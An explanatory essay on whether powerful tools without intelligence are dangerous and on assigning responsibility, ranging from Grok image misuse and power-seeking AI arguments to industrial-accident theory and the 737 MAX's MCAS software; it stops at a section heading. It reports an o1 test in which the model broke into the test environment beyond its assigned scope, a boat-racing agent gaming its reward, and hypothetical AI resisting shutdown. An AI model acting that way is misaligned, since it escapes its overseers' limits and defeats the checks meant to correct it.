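# Can a powerful tool without intelligence be dangerous, and who answers for the harm?

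## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that builds software for tasks people do by thinking, has revived two older questions about technology. The first is whether a tool that has no intelligence can do serious harm. The second is who is responsible when a tool does harm, the people who designed it, the organisation that put it into service or the person operating it. Engineers and courts faced both questions over boilers, cars and aircraft long before chatbots existed. The questions returned to the news in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as Franzen recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). People who reject such warnings still disagree about where the danger lies. Franzen fears people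 who use AI to hurt other people, while Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart* (2026) puts the danger in systems too stupid for the critical work they now do.

### "Just a tool"

People in this debate often say that AI is "just a tool". Brett Codes, a software developer, complains in the blog post *AI is not “just a tool”* (2026) that people say this either to trivialise something complicated or to excuse their use of a dangerous product, and examples of both are easy to find.

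Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, argues in the calming way, though not in those exact words. At a Stanford event on 9 April 2026, according to a transcript that Shimabukuro (2026) tidied up with ChatGPT, Huang described AI as software running on computers, "not an alien", and wanted people to stop fearing it so that they would take advantage of the tool. By September he was telling CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*, points out that rapid AI development sells more Nvidia chips, though more spending on AI security would sell them too. Huang denies that AI will cause a catastrophe, but he does not claim that it is harmless. He calls safety "paramount", and on 28 September his company released a system to monitor AI agents and stop them when they exceed their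 authority.

His premise is true, but his conclusion does not follow from it. JNS's *The dangers of AI*, an opinion column, also calls AI a tool that cannot "plot" to kill anyone, but adds that a meteor, an escaped virus and a nuclear bomb have no plans either. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* makes the same point with an example closer to office life, arguing that an unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight can cause major harm and "needs no ambitions of its own" to do so.

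People used the phrase to shift blame in the case of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network X. Around the new year, people were using Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images, and Fortune (2026) reported protests from officials in Britain, the European Union, India, Malaysia and Brazil, among others. An X account called DogeDesigner defended Grok by comparing it to a pen. Musk and X's official account replied that anyone who created illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Roboin, *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging*, 2026). They placed legal responsibility on users, but India's IT ministry addressed its notice to X and gave the company 72 hours to report what action it had taken (Gulf News, *Musk says users, not Grok, are liable*).

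xAI has since taken its view to court. On 14 July 2026 it sued one of its own users over sexual images of children that it says he made with Grok. Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot* calls this one of the first times an AI company has sued a customer for what he made with its product, and sets beside it an estimate from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced roughly 23,000 sexualised images of children in eleven days. If the man did what xAI alleges, he is to blame for it. But blame is not a fixed sum, and his guilt takes nothing off anyone else's. A court can find that he acted wickedly and that the company should have made the act harder.

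Elavsky (2025), in *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, uses cars to show that harm depends on more than the user. Elavsky, who studies the making of tools, accepts that AI is a tool and that its use matters, but objects to the word "just". Seat belts save lives whether or not the driver is any good, and someone other than the driver decides whether the car has them. Treating technology as neutral doesn't make the user solely responsible either. Mekelberg, in *AI should be about humans harnessing machines*, holds that technology is morally neutral and concludes that its inventors, those who introduce it and especially its regulators decide whether it does good or harm.

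People argue the two questions together because both uses of the phrase start from the premise that the system has no will of its own. One speaker infers that the system cannot be a menace, and another that whoever was using it is responsible for whatever it does. Claims of great danger also get mixed up with blame. Huang has suggested that the AI companies asking for a slowdown really want protection from liability. "They're asking to be relieved of the laws we do have," he said, as Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* reports. That is a guess about motives, and he told his audience to "read between the lines" for it. The US vice president, JD Vance, treated the same warnings as something like a confession. NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation* quotes him arguing that people who say they have built Frankenstein should stop building it, and should hand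 out the means of defence before they ask governments for rules.

### Tools, agents and what sets them apart

The speakers' terms are too broad for these arguments. Brett Codes defines a tool as "something that people make or fashion or adapt to accomplish specific tasks", which covers every machine built for a purpose, including machines that plan. For the question of danger, a **tool** is better understood as a system that does what people set it to do and has no goals of its own. An **agent** is a system that pursues an objective by choosing and carrying out its own steps, even if a person set the objective.

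The same software can be a tool or an agent. A language model is a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it. It works as a tool when it answers a question, and as an agent when it has a goal, a network connection and permission to run commands until the job is done. People who disagree about AI disagree partly about which description will fit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the picture of it as a separate and highly autonomous species.

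**Intelligence** means competence at cognitive tasks such as prediction, reasoning and planning. It does not imply consciousness. ITWeb and Random Lengths News both object that nobody has settled what intelligence is. They have a point, but the argument can proceed with a definition based on performance. This definition also resolves some of the disagreement. Random Lengths News says that AI is "not intelligent at all" because it generates statistical predictions, but under this definition, the better a system predicts, the more intelligent it is in that respect.

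**Capability** is the size and kind of effect a system can produce, whoever or whatever directs it. AI researchers often use the word to mean skill. For example, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey from the French Center for AI Safety, lists deception among the dangerous capabilities. This report treats such skills as part of intelligence, to separate what a system can work out from what it can do to the world. **Autonomy** is the degree to which a system acts without a person approving each step.

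Intelligence, autonomy and capability often arrive together, which makes it easy to take them for one thing. Three familiar machines pull them apart.

A chess engine such as Stockfish plays better than any human. It searches enormous numbers of positions and picks the move that leads to the best outcome it can find. Within chess, that is intelligence by any performance standard, and it resembles an agent's choice of means to an end. But the engine only outputs moves, and playing one only changes the pieces on a board. The engine is harmless because of what it is connected to, which has little to do with its intelligence.

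A basic robotic lawn mower drives in a straight line until it meets an obstacle or the wire marking the edge of the lawn, then turns and continues. It has a good deal of autonomy because it does this on a timer while its owners are out. It has next to no intelligence because its turning rule does not depend on how much grass remains uncut. Newer models that map the garden with cameras have somewhat more. The basic mower could cut a child's foot or kill a hedgehog, but it could not do much worse however long it ran unsupervised.

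A hydrogen bomb has vast capability, no intelligence and almost no autonomy. The 1954 American test Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons, roughly a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. The weapon stays where people put it until they arm and release it, and its fuze sets it off at a chosen height without any judgement.

A tool without intelligence can do serious harm, as the bomb shows, because it can destroy a city. Two harder questions remain in dispute. Can such a tool do serious harm that nobody chose? And how much more dangerous does a capable tool become when it also has intelligence or autonomy? The three machines show only that these properties can exist separately, not that they are harmless in combination. A machine that applied a chess engine's competence to planning, and controlled something important, could pose risks that a chess engine does not.

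### How much harm is serious

A **hazard** is a source of possible harm, and **risk** is that harm weighed by its likelihood. In the simplest version one multiplies them:

risk = probability of the harm × size of the harm

A one-in-a-million yearly chance of an event that kills a billion people then comes to an expected thousand deaths a year, as does a machine that kills ten people at a time, a hundred times a year. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at about 10 per cent. Mekelberg compares this with a 10 per cent chance of rain, when one might leave the umbrella at home. The probability is the same, but the hazards differ so much that nobody would treat the risks alike.

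For the question of danger, serious harm ranges from a single event that kills many people, such as an airliner crash, to a threat to civilisation. Grey and Segerie offer a scale for this range. Individual and local harms stay within particular people or communities. Catastrophic harms affect about a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people today, but leave room for recovery. Existential harms either end humanity or permanently prevent it from recovering its potential. The scale is less precise than the 10 per cent figure suggests, because it counts people affected rather than people killed. The influenza of 1918, one of their examples of catastrophe, killed 50 to 100 million people, well under a tenth of those then alive. An accident that killed a hundred thousand people in one city would still rank as local, though most people would call it serious.

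Multiplying probability by severity also starts to mislead for the most severe harms. Societies make most machines safer by studying accidents, and Huang relies on this when he compares AI to the car, which became safer as it developed. Grey and Segerie reply, in effect, that nobody would be left to study an extinction. Two hazards with the same expected toll can therefore call for different treatment if people would get a second try after only one of them.

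Money losses of any size fall below the line, and so do the Grok images, which injured many people but caused no reported deaths. Such cases can still show how a failure spreads or how blame gets divided.

### Three kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can ask for a cause, for someone to blame, or for someone to pay.

**Causal responsibility** belongs to anything that helped bring about the harm, including an object such as a rusty bolt. **Moral responsibility** belongs to those who deserve blame, and philosophers usually require that the person had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might follow. **Legal responsibility** belongs to whoever must compensate the victim or face punishment under current law. If a child runs out from behind a van and a driver cannot stop in time, the driver causes the injury but does not deserve blame. An employer may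 have to pay for harm caused by a careless delivery driver even if the employer did nothing wrong. Someone who plants a bomb that fails to go off deserves blame even though nobody was hurt.

Confusing these senses seriously weakens the argument. Grey and Segerie sort AI risks by who or what bears "primary responsibility": people who use AI as a tool, the system itself, or the interaction of many systems and institutions. This is useful as a classification of causes because it shows where one might intervene. But if the system itself produced the bad behaviour, it does not follow that the system is to blame or that its maker isn't. Nor does identifying the cause settle whether there can be a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm for which no person can fairly be blamed.

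A power saw can illustrate the terms for the people involved. The **maker** is the person or organisation that designs and builds the saw. The **deployer** is the construction firm that buys it and puts it to use on a building site, and the **operator** is the carpenter who cuts with it. Deployers and operators are both **users**.

Suppose the blade guard sticks open and the carpenter loses a finger. If the firm had wedged the guard open to speed up the work, the claim against it is for **negligence**, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The carpenter has to show that a sensible firm would have acted differently. If the guard stuck because of a flaw in one spring that the maker missed despite good inspections, the maker may not be liable for negligence but would still have to pay under **strict liability**, which is liability for harm without proof that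 anyone was careless. The carpenter must still prove that the saw was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If the carpenter instead attacks a colleague with a working saw, that is **misuse**, the use of a system to cause harm on purpose, and most people would blame only the carpenter.

Some table saws have a brake that stops the blade within milliseconds of touching skin. A maker who leaves it out saves money and knows that some operators will be tired or clumsy. If one of them makes a mistake and loses a finger, both that mistake and the maker's decision are causes of the injury.

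The comparison of Grok to a pen looks weaker once these roles are named, because a pen seller does not also publish what the customer writes. The person who types the request is the operator, and xAI is the maker. The deployer is X, which has the same owner and, Roboin notes, had begun to place an image-editing button on pictures that people posted. An analysis in Tech Policy Press bases its case against the company on the fact that executives and engineers decided how Grok would behave on X, and that the company supplied the tools for both making and publishing the images.

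## Four views on what makes a system dangerous

A hydrogen bomb can do serious harm without intelligence. For machines that have some intelligence, people hold four views about what to worry about. One group of philosophers and AI researchers fears a system that combines intelligence with goals. Other writers fear capability itself, whoever directs it. People who study industrial accidents look at how fast a system runs and how tightly its parts connect, while critics of the AI industry tend to look at the companies, armies and governments that decide how to use a machine. A person can hold more than one of these views, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has written influential arguments for two.

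### Intelligence joined to goals

Joseph Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a case for fearing intelligent systems with goals, while he worked at Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. The paper singles out systems with three properties. Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. (In the terms defined earlier, this is mostly intelligence, though of a kind that soon brings capability.) Agentic planning means that the system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of its objectives. Strategic awareness means that the model is good enough to show what would follow if, for example, the system gained more computing power or people tried to turn it off.

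Many impressive programs lack at least one of these. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, plans ahead, but it models only the game. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request is planning in Carlsmith's sense only if it writes the plan to advance an objective of its own.

Nearly any objective is easier to reach with more money, more computers and less interference, and hard to reach once somebody has switched the system off. A system with all three properties can work this out because it is strategically aware, act on it because it can plan, and might succeed if it is skilled enough. It doesn't need a love of power or a fear of death. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread and isn't cleverer than the people trying to contain it. He argues that if a system doesn't seek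 power, the power it already has limits the harm it can do, and it won't fight back when people step in. He therefore finds it much harder to see how such harm could reach an existential scale before people noticed and corrected it.

He then reached an estimate by multiplying six probabilities, each of which assumes that the claims before it are true. He put 65 per cent on such systems becoming feasible by 2070, 80 per cent on people having strong incentives to build them, and 40 per cent on safe ones being much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. He put 65 per cent on some of the unsafe ones seeking power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage, 40 per cent on this permanently disempowering humanity, and 95 per cent on that being an existential catastrophe.

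0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

A year later he had raised the total above 10 per cent. He calls the figure highly unstable. It is the product of the six numbers, so halving any one of them halves the total.

Carlsmith built on two ideas that Bostrom published in 2012. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a system's intelligence doesn't limit what its goals can be, so a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same means, such as resources and survival. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, add the premise that people could build an AI with a decisive advantage over humans, and conclude that it is possible to build AI that threatens humanity's existence. This conclusion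 is modest because it concerns only what is possible. The dispute is about how likely anyone is to build and deploy such a system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Critics such as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) treat the book as the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom. In the *Resources for Chapter 3* on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI "wants" something, whether or not it feels anything, if it reliably steers the world towards a certain kind of outcome and adapts to obstacles. They also think that an AI develops such wants as it becomes more skilled. In *How could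 a machine end up with its own priorities?*, they suggest that curing ageing would take a dogged and strategic AI, and that companies that want such problems solved will push their systems in that direction.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a small example from a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The model had to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but a fault had kept that computer from starting. OpenAI reported that o1 found a way into the system running the test, started the target computer itself and had it print the text. Persistence at an assigned task is far from a desire to rule anyone, but their argument depends on the habit o1 showed when it treated the limits of the test as another obstacle.

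The best-known sceptics accept more of this picture than they seem to. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes Andreessen, a venture capitalist, calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argued in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct behind the urge to dominate. In January 2024 he told TIME that the desire to dominate has nothing to do with intelligence, and that machines will be subservient because "We set their goals". Even so, in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every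 domain. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that a machine becomes dangerous in this way only if it has something like a will, but Yudkowsky expects training to produce one, while LeCun expects engineers to leave it out.

LeCun's argument works against the idea of a machine that craves power for its own sake, but none of his opponents' arguments depend on such a machine. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply to him on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that even animals often dominate others to get something else, such as mates or food. Setting a machine's goals doesn't remove the problem either, because people are bad at specifying what they want. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe a program whose designers wanted it to win a boat-racing game but rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to steer in circles, collecting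 points endlessly instead of racing.

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes a better objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which splits instrumental convergence into claims of increasing strength. Power may help with most goals, but it doesn't follow that agents will pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An AI would have to care remarkably little about everything else to disempower humanity for the sake of power. Thorstad's example of a mildly misaligned goal, valuing green tea slightly too much, would not be enough.

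The usual example of how an AI could care so little comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He imagines a superintelligent system that is ordered to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours to speed up the trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That proves little, since a chatbot can accurately describe people's objections to a plan like this and still cut corners halfway through a long task. Thorstad's logical point doesn't depend on the chatbot's answer. But Carlsmith doesn't need a wide range of AI systems to seek catastrophic power, only some of those that people deploy. That is easier to believe, though he must then explain how a few rogue systems would defeat both humanity and all the well-behaved systems.

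Some researchers would avoid the dispute by building advanced AI as a tool with no goals, or at least by never combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Whether that would be enough depends on what people could do with the tool.

### Capability in anyone's hands

The people using a machine can supply the planning and strategic awareness on Carlsmith's list. For example, an intelligence agency could use an AI that is superb at hacking, persuasion and analysis but does nothing until asked. The agency would choose which foreign ministries to break into, decide when to attack and when to stay hidden, and work out how to respond to each countermeasure.

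In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, an AI assigned to make paperclips turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. The victims would be no better off if the AI had no strategic sense and a human master who wanted power planned each step and hid the project from the authorities. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant around 2010, is a real but far milder example. The worm had no aims of its own, but its makers, by most accounts the United States and Israel, spent years preparing the attack.

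The person and the machine together now meet all of Carlsmith's conditions, but it matters which of them does the planning. Police can arrest a conspirator and intercept messages between people, whereas engineers have to find and correct a misaligned model, perhaps without understanding why it behaves as it does. A person can also direct only so many systems at a time, which probably makes a catastrophe under human direction slower and smaller. It could still come first, because it requires a less capable machine.

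It is hard to see how solving the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, would deal with both dangers at once. A tool that does exactly what its operator intends is aligned in one reasonable sense, but its obedience is dangerous when the operator is a terrorist. The maker can train the system to refuse harmful requests, but this helps only if the terrorist can't undo that training or find another system without it.

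It is less clear that a catastrophe of this kind would be existential. If a ruler used AI to take control of the world and kept it permanently, everyone else would have lost any say in the future, which meets the definition even if most of them survived. But rulers die, their deputies quarrel, and a machine with no goals will follow the commands of whoever inherits the password. Anyone who predicts permanent tyranny by this route has to explain how it would survive a change of ruler.

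The danger also doesn't require a would-be ruler. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence is a threat because of the power it would confer and because it would make dangerous technologies easier to develop. He thinks many people have wrongly dismissed existential risk because they found rogue machines implausible. If he is right, artificial superintelligence could be dangerous even if Andreessen is correct about the category error.

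AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools*, a wiki page from a research group that studies the future of AI, sets out the argument that AI adds to the risk from other technologies. Some of these, such as engineered plagues, would put humanity at risk if anyone developed them, and AI will speed up their development and give more people access to them. One version of the argument is that AI could do the work of the many people large projects have always needed. This would make genocide easier to carry out, because its planners would no longer have to recruit so many people, most of whom won't join in and some of whom will try to stop it.

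AI Impacts also notes that such arguments show only the direction of an effect, not its size. More cognitive labour should speed up defences too, since an AI that helps one biologist design a virus may also help a thousand others design the vaccine.

Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis" considers what would happen if the defenders could not keep up. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. People have drawn many white balls, which are beneficial, and some grey ones, which are mixed. They have not yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is "easy nukes". A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only an industrial state can readily produce, but nobody knew this until twentieth-century physicists discovered it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could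 have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them.

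A little arithmetic shows how much depends on access. If n people can each cause a disaster, and each has a probability p of doing so in a given year, independently of the others, then

probability of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each person with the means to cause a disaster has an independent one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. If ten people have the means, the yearly chance of a disaster is about one in 100,000. If a million people have them, it is 63 per cent. The risk rises because more people have the weapon, even though the weapon is the same and its owners are on average no cleverer or nastier.

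In the TIME interview, LeCun's answer to misuse is "my good AI against your bad AI", with the smarter and better machines acting as police. The interviewer objected that real police have a monopoly on the use of force. LeCun replied that anyone in the United States can buy a gun, and called guns a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. That comparison is awkward for his view that powerful AI should be openly available. His answer may hold for hacking, because a program that finds a weakness can also help to repair it. It fails for easy nukes, because having a bomb doesn't protect a city from someone else's.

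Nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom acknowledges that the policing he thinks might save a vulnerable world, which would have to be thorough enough to stop anyone anywhere, would itself be dangerous in the wrong hands.

### Speed and tight connection

An older literature deals with disasters that nobody intended. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines, published an early warning in *Science* in 1960. He was willing to accept the common reassurance that people would always be able to understand the machines they had built, but he argued that the understanding might come too late. A machine that works much faster than its supervisors can finish an action before they grasp what it is doing.

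Wiener was thinking of programs that learn, such as Arthur Samuel's draughts player, which could beat Samuel after some hours of training. But his point about time also applies to machines that don't learn. He concluded that if people can't interrupt a machine once it has started, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. A machine built to win a war game on points might do so even if winning destroyed the country. Writers on AI alignment often quote this advice about purposes, but Wiener thought it urgent because machines act quickly.

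Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, extended the argument from single machines to whole plants in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He looked at interactive complexity, the degree to which parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't readily see. He also looked at tight coupling, a lack of slack that makes steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, so a fault reaches the next part before anyone can step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so most of its crises can wait, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow expected accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called them normal accidents because, though they may be rare, the system's structure will produce one sooner or later.

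He had in mind the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. The pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped, pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Coolant escaped for more than two hours, while the operators, whose instruments suggested that the reactor held too much water, cut back the emergency supply. Each fault was ordinary, and the operators couldn't see how the faults were connected.

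Perrow doubted that more safety equipment would help, since every added device is another part that can interact with the rest. He doubted that management would help either, because complex systems need operators who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need operators who follow procedures strictly, and he didn't believe that an organisation could have both. He advised giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

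The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident. Eighteen months before the accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where an operator worked out what was wrong and shut off the flow. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. If passing it on could have prevented the accident, the complexity of the system did not make the accident inevitable.

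Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a theory that can account for the memo. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control over a whole system. A controller, which may be an operator, a program, a manager or a regulator, acts on a process, receives feedback and relies on a model of the process's state. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because a controller's model no longer matches reality. The operators at Three Mile Island had a false model of the valve, and the people who could have corrected it did not reach them. Leveson would count both as failures of control, whereas Perrow's critics would have to blame either the plant or the office.

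On her account, an accident can happen without any part breaking. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, and its investigators thought the most likely explanation was that the sensors registered the jolt of the landing legs unfolding as touchdown. The software then shut off the engines, as its instructions required, while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The legs, sensors and software had all done what their designers expected. Testing each part more thoroughly might not have saved the craft, because the fault was in how the parts worked together.

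Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply similar reasoning to AI. They write the gap between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can control as

G = C(AI) − C(control)

and concede that neither quantity has an agreed scale, so that the formula is only shorthand. It does bring out one thing. People can lose control of a limited system if they connect it to important decisions or run it on a scale that nobody can supervise, and the machine need not get any cleverer.

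Speed and coupling explain how a failure spreads, but not how much harm it will do. A failure in a tightly coupled printing works, for example, can waste a lot of paper but do little other harm. Perrow allowed for this by judging technologies on their potential for catastrophe as well as on their structure.

### People and institutions

Leveson counts managers and regulators as part of the system, and one could go further and argue that they matter more than the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who compare AI to electricity, come close to this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They separate what an AI can do from the power people give it. They expect people to keep control partly because organisations adopt new technology slowly, as when factories took about forty years to reorganise around electric motors. They think companies that try AI in small matters will find out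 where it fails before they trust it in large ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor would fight most misuse outside the model. A language model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, because the difference lies in what the user does with the email. Email providers and banks are better placed to catch the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, but they still expect it to worsen inequality and concentrate power if institutions let it.

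Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, would stop talking about machine intelligence. In *The AI Con* (2025), they treat "AI" as a marketing label for many kinds of automation and regard predictions of doom as a form of advertising, because they make the product seem impressive. They worry about the harm done by employers and governments that use the label as cover for cutting jobs, watching people or letting a program decide who gets welfare benefits. They may be right about the advertising, but a seller's motive for exaggerating a danger isn't evidence that the danger is absent.

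Narayanan and Kapoor count on institutions to be cautious out of self-interest. Bales and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they will be. Competition between companies or governments may reward progress over safety, and an army might give AI control of its drones because AI is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a reckless army is an institutional failure, which is what they want people to study. That reply is fair but too easy, because people contribute to every accident. The claim that people caused the harm will fit any case unless whoever makes it can specify who should have acted differently and how.

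The bluntest version of the view is that technology is neutral, and any good or bad that results from a tool comes from its users. The American philosopher Joseph Pitt has defended this by asking opponents to point to a value in the design drawings of a highway bridge, where he finds only materials and measurements.

Pitt's bridge example was a reply to Langdon Winner, an American political theorist who argued in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" (1980) that a design can settle a political question. Winner's famous example was the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. He repeated a biographer's claim that the planner Robert Moses had made them too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the beaches. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later pointed out that the law barred buses from those parkways anyway, and the story now looks doubtful.

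A less famous example supports Winner's argument better. Researchers at the University of California developed a tomato harvester so expensive that only large farms could use it profitably. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 to about 600. The machine was also rough on the fruit, so breeders produced tougher, less tasty tomatoes. None of this required anyone to intend harm to small farmers.

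A tool's design makes some uses easy and others difficult, and its designers can often foresee which. One tool can therefore be more dangerous than another in the same hands, even though Pitt is right that a drawing has no wishes, and tools by definition have no aims.

### What each view predicts

Disasters that have already happened can test these views, up to a point, if their holders commit themselves in advance.

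| Where the danger lies | What its holders should expect to find | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence joined to goals | Tools do bounded harm, and people can stop it once they notice it. | A tool without goals threatens civilisation, or keeps doing harm while people try to stop it. |
| Capability in anyone's hands | The toll rises with what a tool can do and with how many people can get hold of it, however simple the tool. | A highly destructive tool stays widely available for years and does little damage. |
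| Speed and tight connection | Harm that nobody chose spreads through parts that mostly work as designed, before anyone can understand and stop it. | Operators have time and clear information, and the disaster happens anyway. |
| People and institutions | The same technology does very different amounts of harm under different owners, managers and rules. | Careful and careless organisations have similar accidents at similar rates. |

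The test is least fair to Carlsmith. He worries about systems more skilled than the machines behind most past accidents, and he accepts that systems without goals can do a lot of harm. A disaster with a simple tool would refute the view that only goals make machines dangerous, but it would count against Carlsmith's view only if the harm had come close to an existential scale.

Most real disasters fit more than one row of the table. To tell the views apart, one can ask whether people would still have died if just one factor had been absent. The answer is a guess, but a much better one when a similar machine failed somewhere else and people caught the problem in time, as they did at Davis-Besse.

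## The Boeing 737 MAX and its flight-control software

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people within five months. Lion Air flight 610 dived into the Java Sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 hit a field outside Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) kept pushing the nose down because one sensor was giving a false reading. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely.

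### What the software did

Boeing built the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. It fitted the 737, which American regulators first approved in 1967, with larger engines that burn less fuel but have to sit higher and further forward on the wing. In some steep manoeuvres the new engines made the nose tend to rise. A rising nose increases the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle gets too steep, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. Boeing added MCAS to push the nose down in those manoeuvres, so that the MAX would handle as the certification rules require.

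MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which swivels through about 17 degrees. Pilots read its position in units of one degree, and a lower number means more nose-down. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, sets out the software's rules in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). MCAS activated only when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps (panels that extend from the wing for take-off and landing) were up, and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. It then moved the stabiliser by an amount calculated from the angle and the speed, and moved it back once the angle had fallen.

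The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one of them per flight. In the original design, the software could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when both the angle of attack and the measured acceleration were high. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that also worked at low speeds. It could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees, according to a Seattle Times article reposted in the forum thread *MAX’s Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, and a high angle of attack was now enough to activate it. From a setting of 5 units, one such movement takes the stabiliser halfway to full nose-down.

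Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with thumb switches on the control column, but pressing them also reset the system. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. When the angle really is too steep, lowering the nose corrects it and the software stops, but a faulty sensor can keep giving a high reading whatever the aircraft does. Boeing had assumed that pilots would undo each movement completely. If they reverse only half a unit after each movement of 2.5, a stabiliser that starts at 5 units reaches full nose-down during the third movement.

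Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS either. On earlier 737s, this cut off any nose-down movement of the stabiliser, but MCAS had to work while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled the cut-off whenever MCAS was active. The sure way to stop MCAS was to flip a switch beside the throttles that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The pilots then had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel.

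### Lion Air flight 610

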